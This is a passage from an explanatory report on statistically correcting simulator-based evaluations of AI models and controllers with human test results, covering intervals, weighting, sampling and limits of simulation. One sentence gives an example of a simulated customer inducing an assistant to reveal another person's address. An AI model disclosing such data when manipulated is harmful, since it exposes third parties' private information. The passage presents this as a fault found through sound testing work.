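| People alone | 62% | 52% to 72% |
| Full correction | 64% | 54% to 74% |
| Correction with 40% weight on the simulator | 63% | 54% to 72% |

With a pass mark of 70 per cent, the assistant would pass with apparent confidence on the simulated results alone. The corrected score is below the mark, but its interval is too wide to rule out a true rate of 70 per cent.

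In this example, however, the full correction is slightly less precise than using the 100 human results alone. The correction removes the simulator's bias, but it adds precision only if the simulator predicts well which tasks will fail. If 18 tasks had passed only in simulation and 2 only with people, the averages would be the same, but the interval would shrink to 8.6 points either side. Reaching that precision with people alone would take about 124 tasks instead of 100. Badithela and colleagues needed 20 to 25 per cent fewer real trials in their robot experiments, but they also describe a case in which the simulator was too inaccurate to help.

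A developer can give a poor simulator less weight. *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference* (2025) includes this option in its general formula. With a weight of 0.4, the estimate here is 62 + 0.4 × (80 − 78) = 62.8 per cent, and its interval is a little narrower than with people alone. Martinon, Merad and Raki provide free software for several versions of the method in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026).

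*Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) checked the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues and found that its intervals were valid, unlike those of an earlier approach. But they are valid only if the developer's paired tasks are a random sample of the tasks that matter and the participants resemble the eventual users. If ten people do ten tasks each, the results are not 100 independent observations, because one impatient person can affect ten of them.

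A single correction also averages over groups. If the simulator's scores are 5 points too high for one group of users and 27 too high for another of the same size, subtracting the average of 16 gives the wrong score for both. The developer needs a sample of real people from each group, and new samples whenever a change to the controller might alter how people respond.

### Where an imperfect simulator is good enough

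Balog and Zhai argue in their book that a simulator need not be perfect, and they support this view with research on search engines. The collections used to test these engines contain incomplete judgments of which documents are relevant, but the gaps rarely change which engine scores higher. This shows that rankings can stay the same when data are missing, but not that they match people's experience. Balog and Zhai also report a 2006 study in which Turpin and Scholer found no significant relationship between a standard score for search engines and people's success at finding relevant documents.

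Their argument holds well for narrowing down a long list of designs. Balog and Zhai recommend using simulation to pick the most promising versions, then testing those with people. An imperfect simulator may cause the best design to be discarded, but every controller is still tested with people before it reaches users.

A simulator can help find faults even if it is wrong about how common the behaviour that triggers them is. If a simulated customer gets an assistant to reveal someone else's address, a developer can confirm the fault by sending the same messages by hand. The search for human movements that make a robot fail is useful for the same reason.

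The argument is weaker for choosing between controllers with similar scores. Suppose tests with people show that a simulator overstates the scores of three controllers by 12, 14 and 17 points. Its error varies by up to 5 points between controllers, so a fourth controller's 3-point lead in simulation could come entirely from that variation.

A developer who tests a controller against a fixed pass mark needs results from real people to correct the simulated score. A claim that the controller does no harm requires many more human results. If 100 independent tests with people produce no harmful outcome, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Adding simulated tests lowers that figure only if the simulator reproduces the reactions that lead to harm, and those 100 tests cannot show whether it does, because none of them ended in harm.
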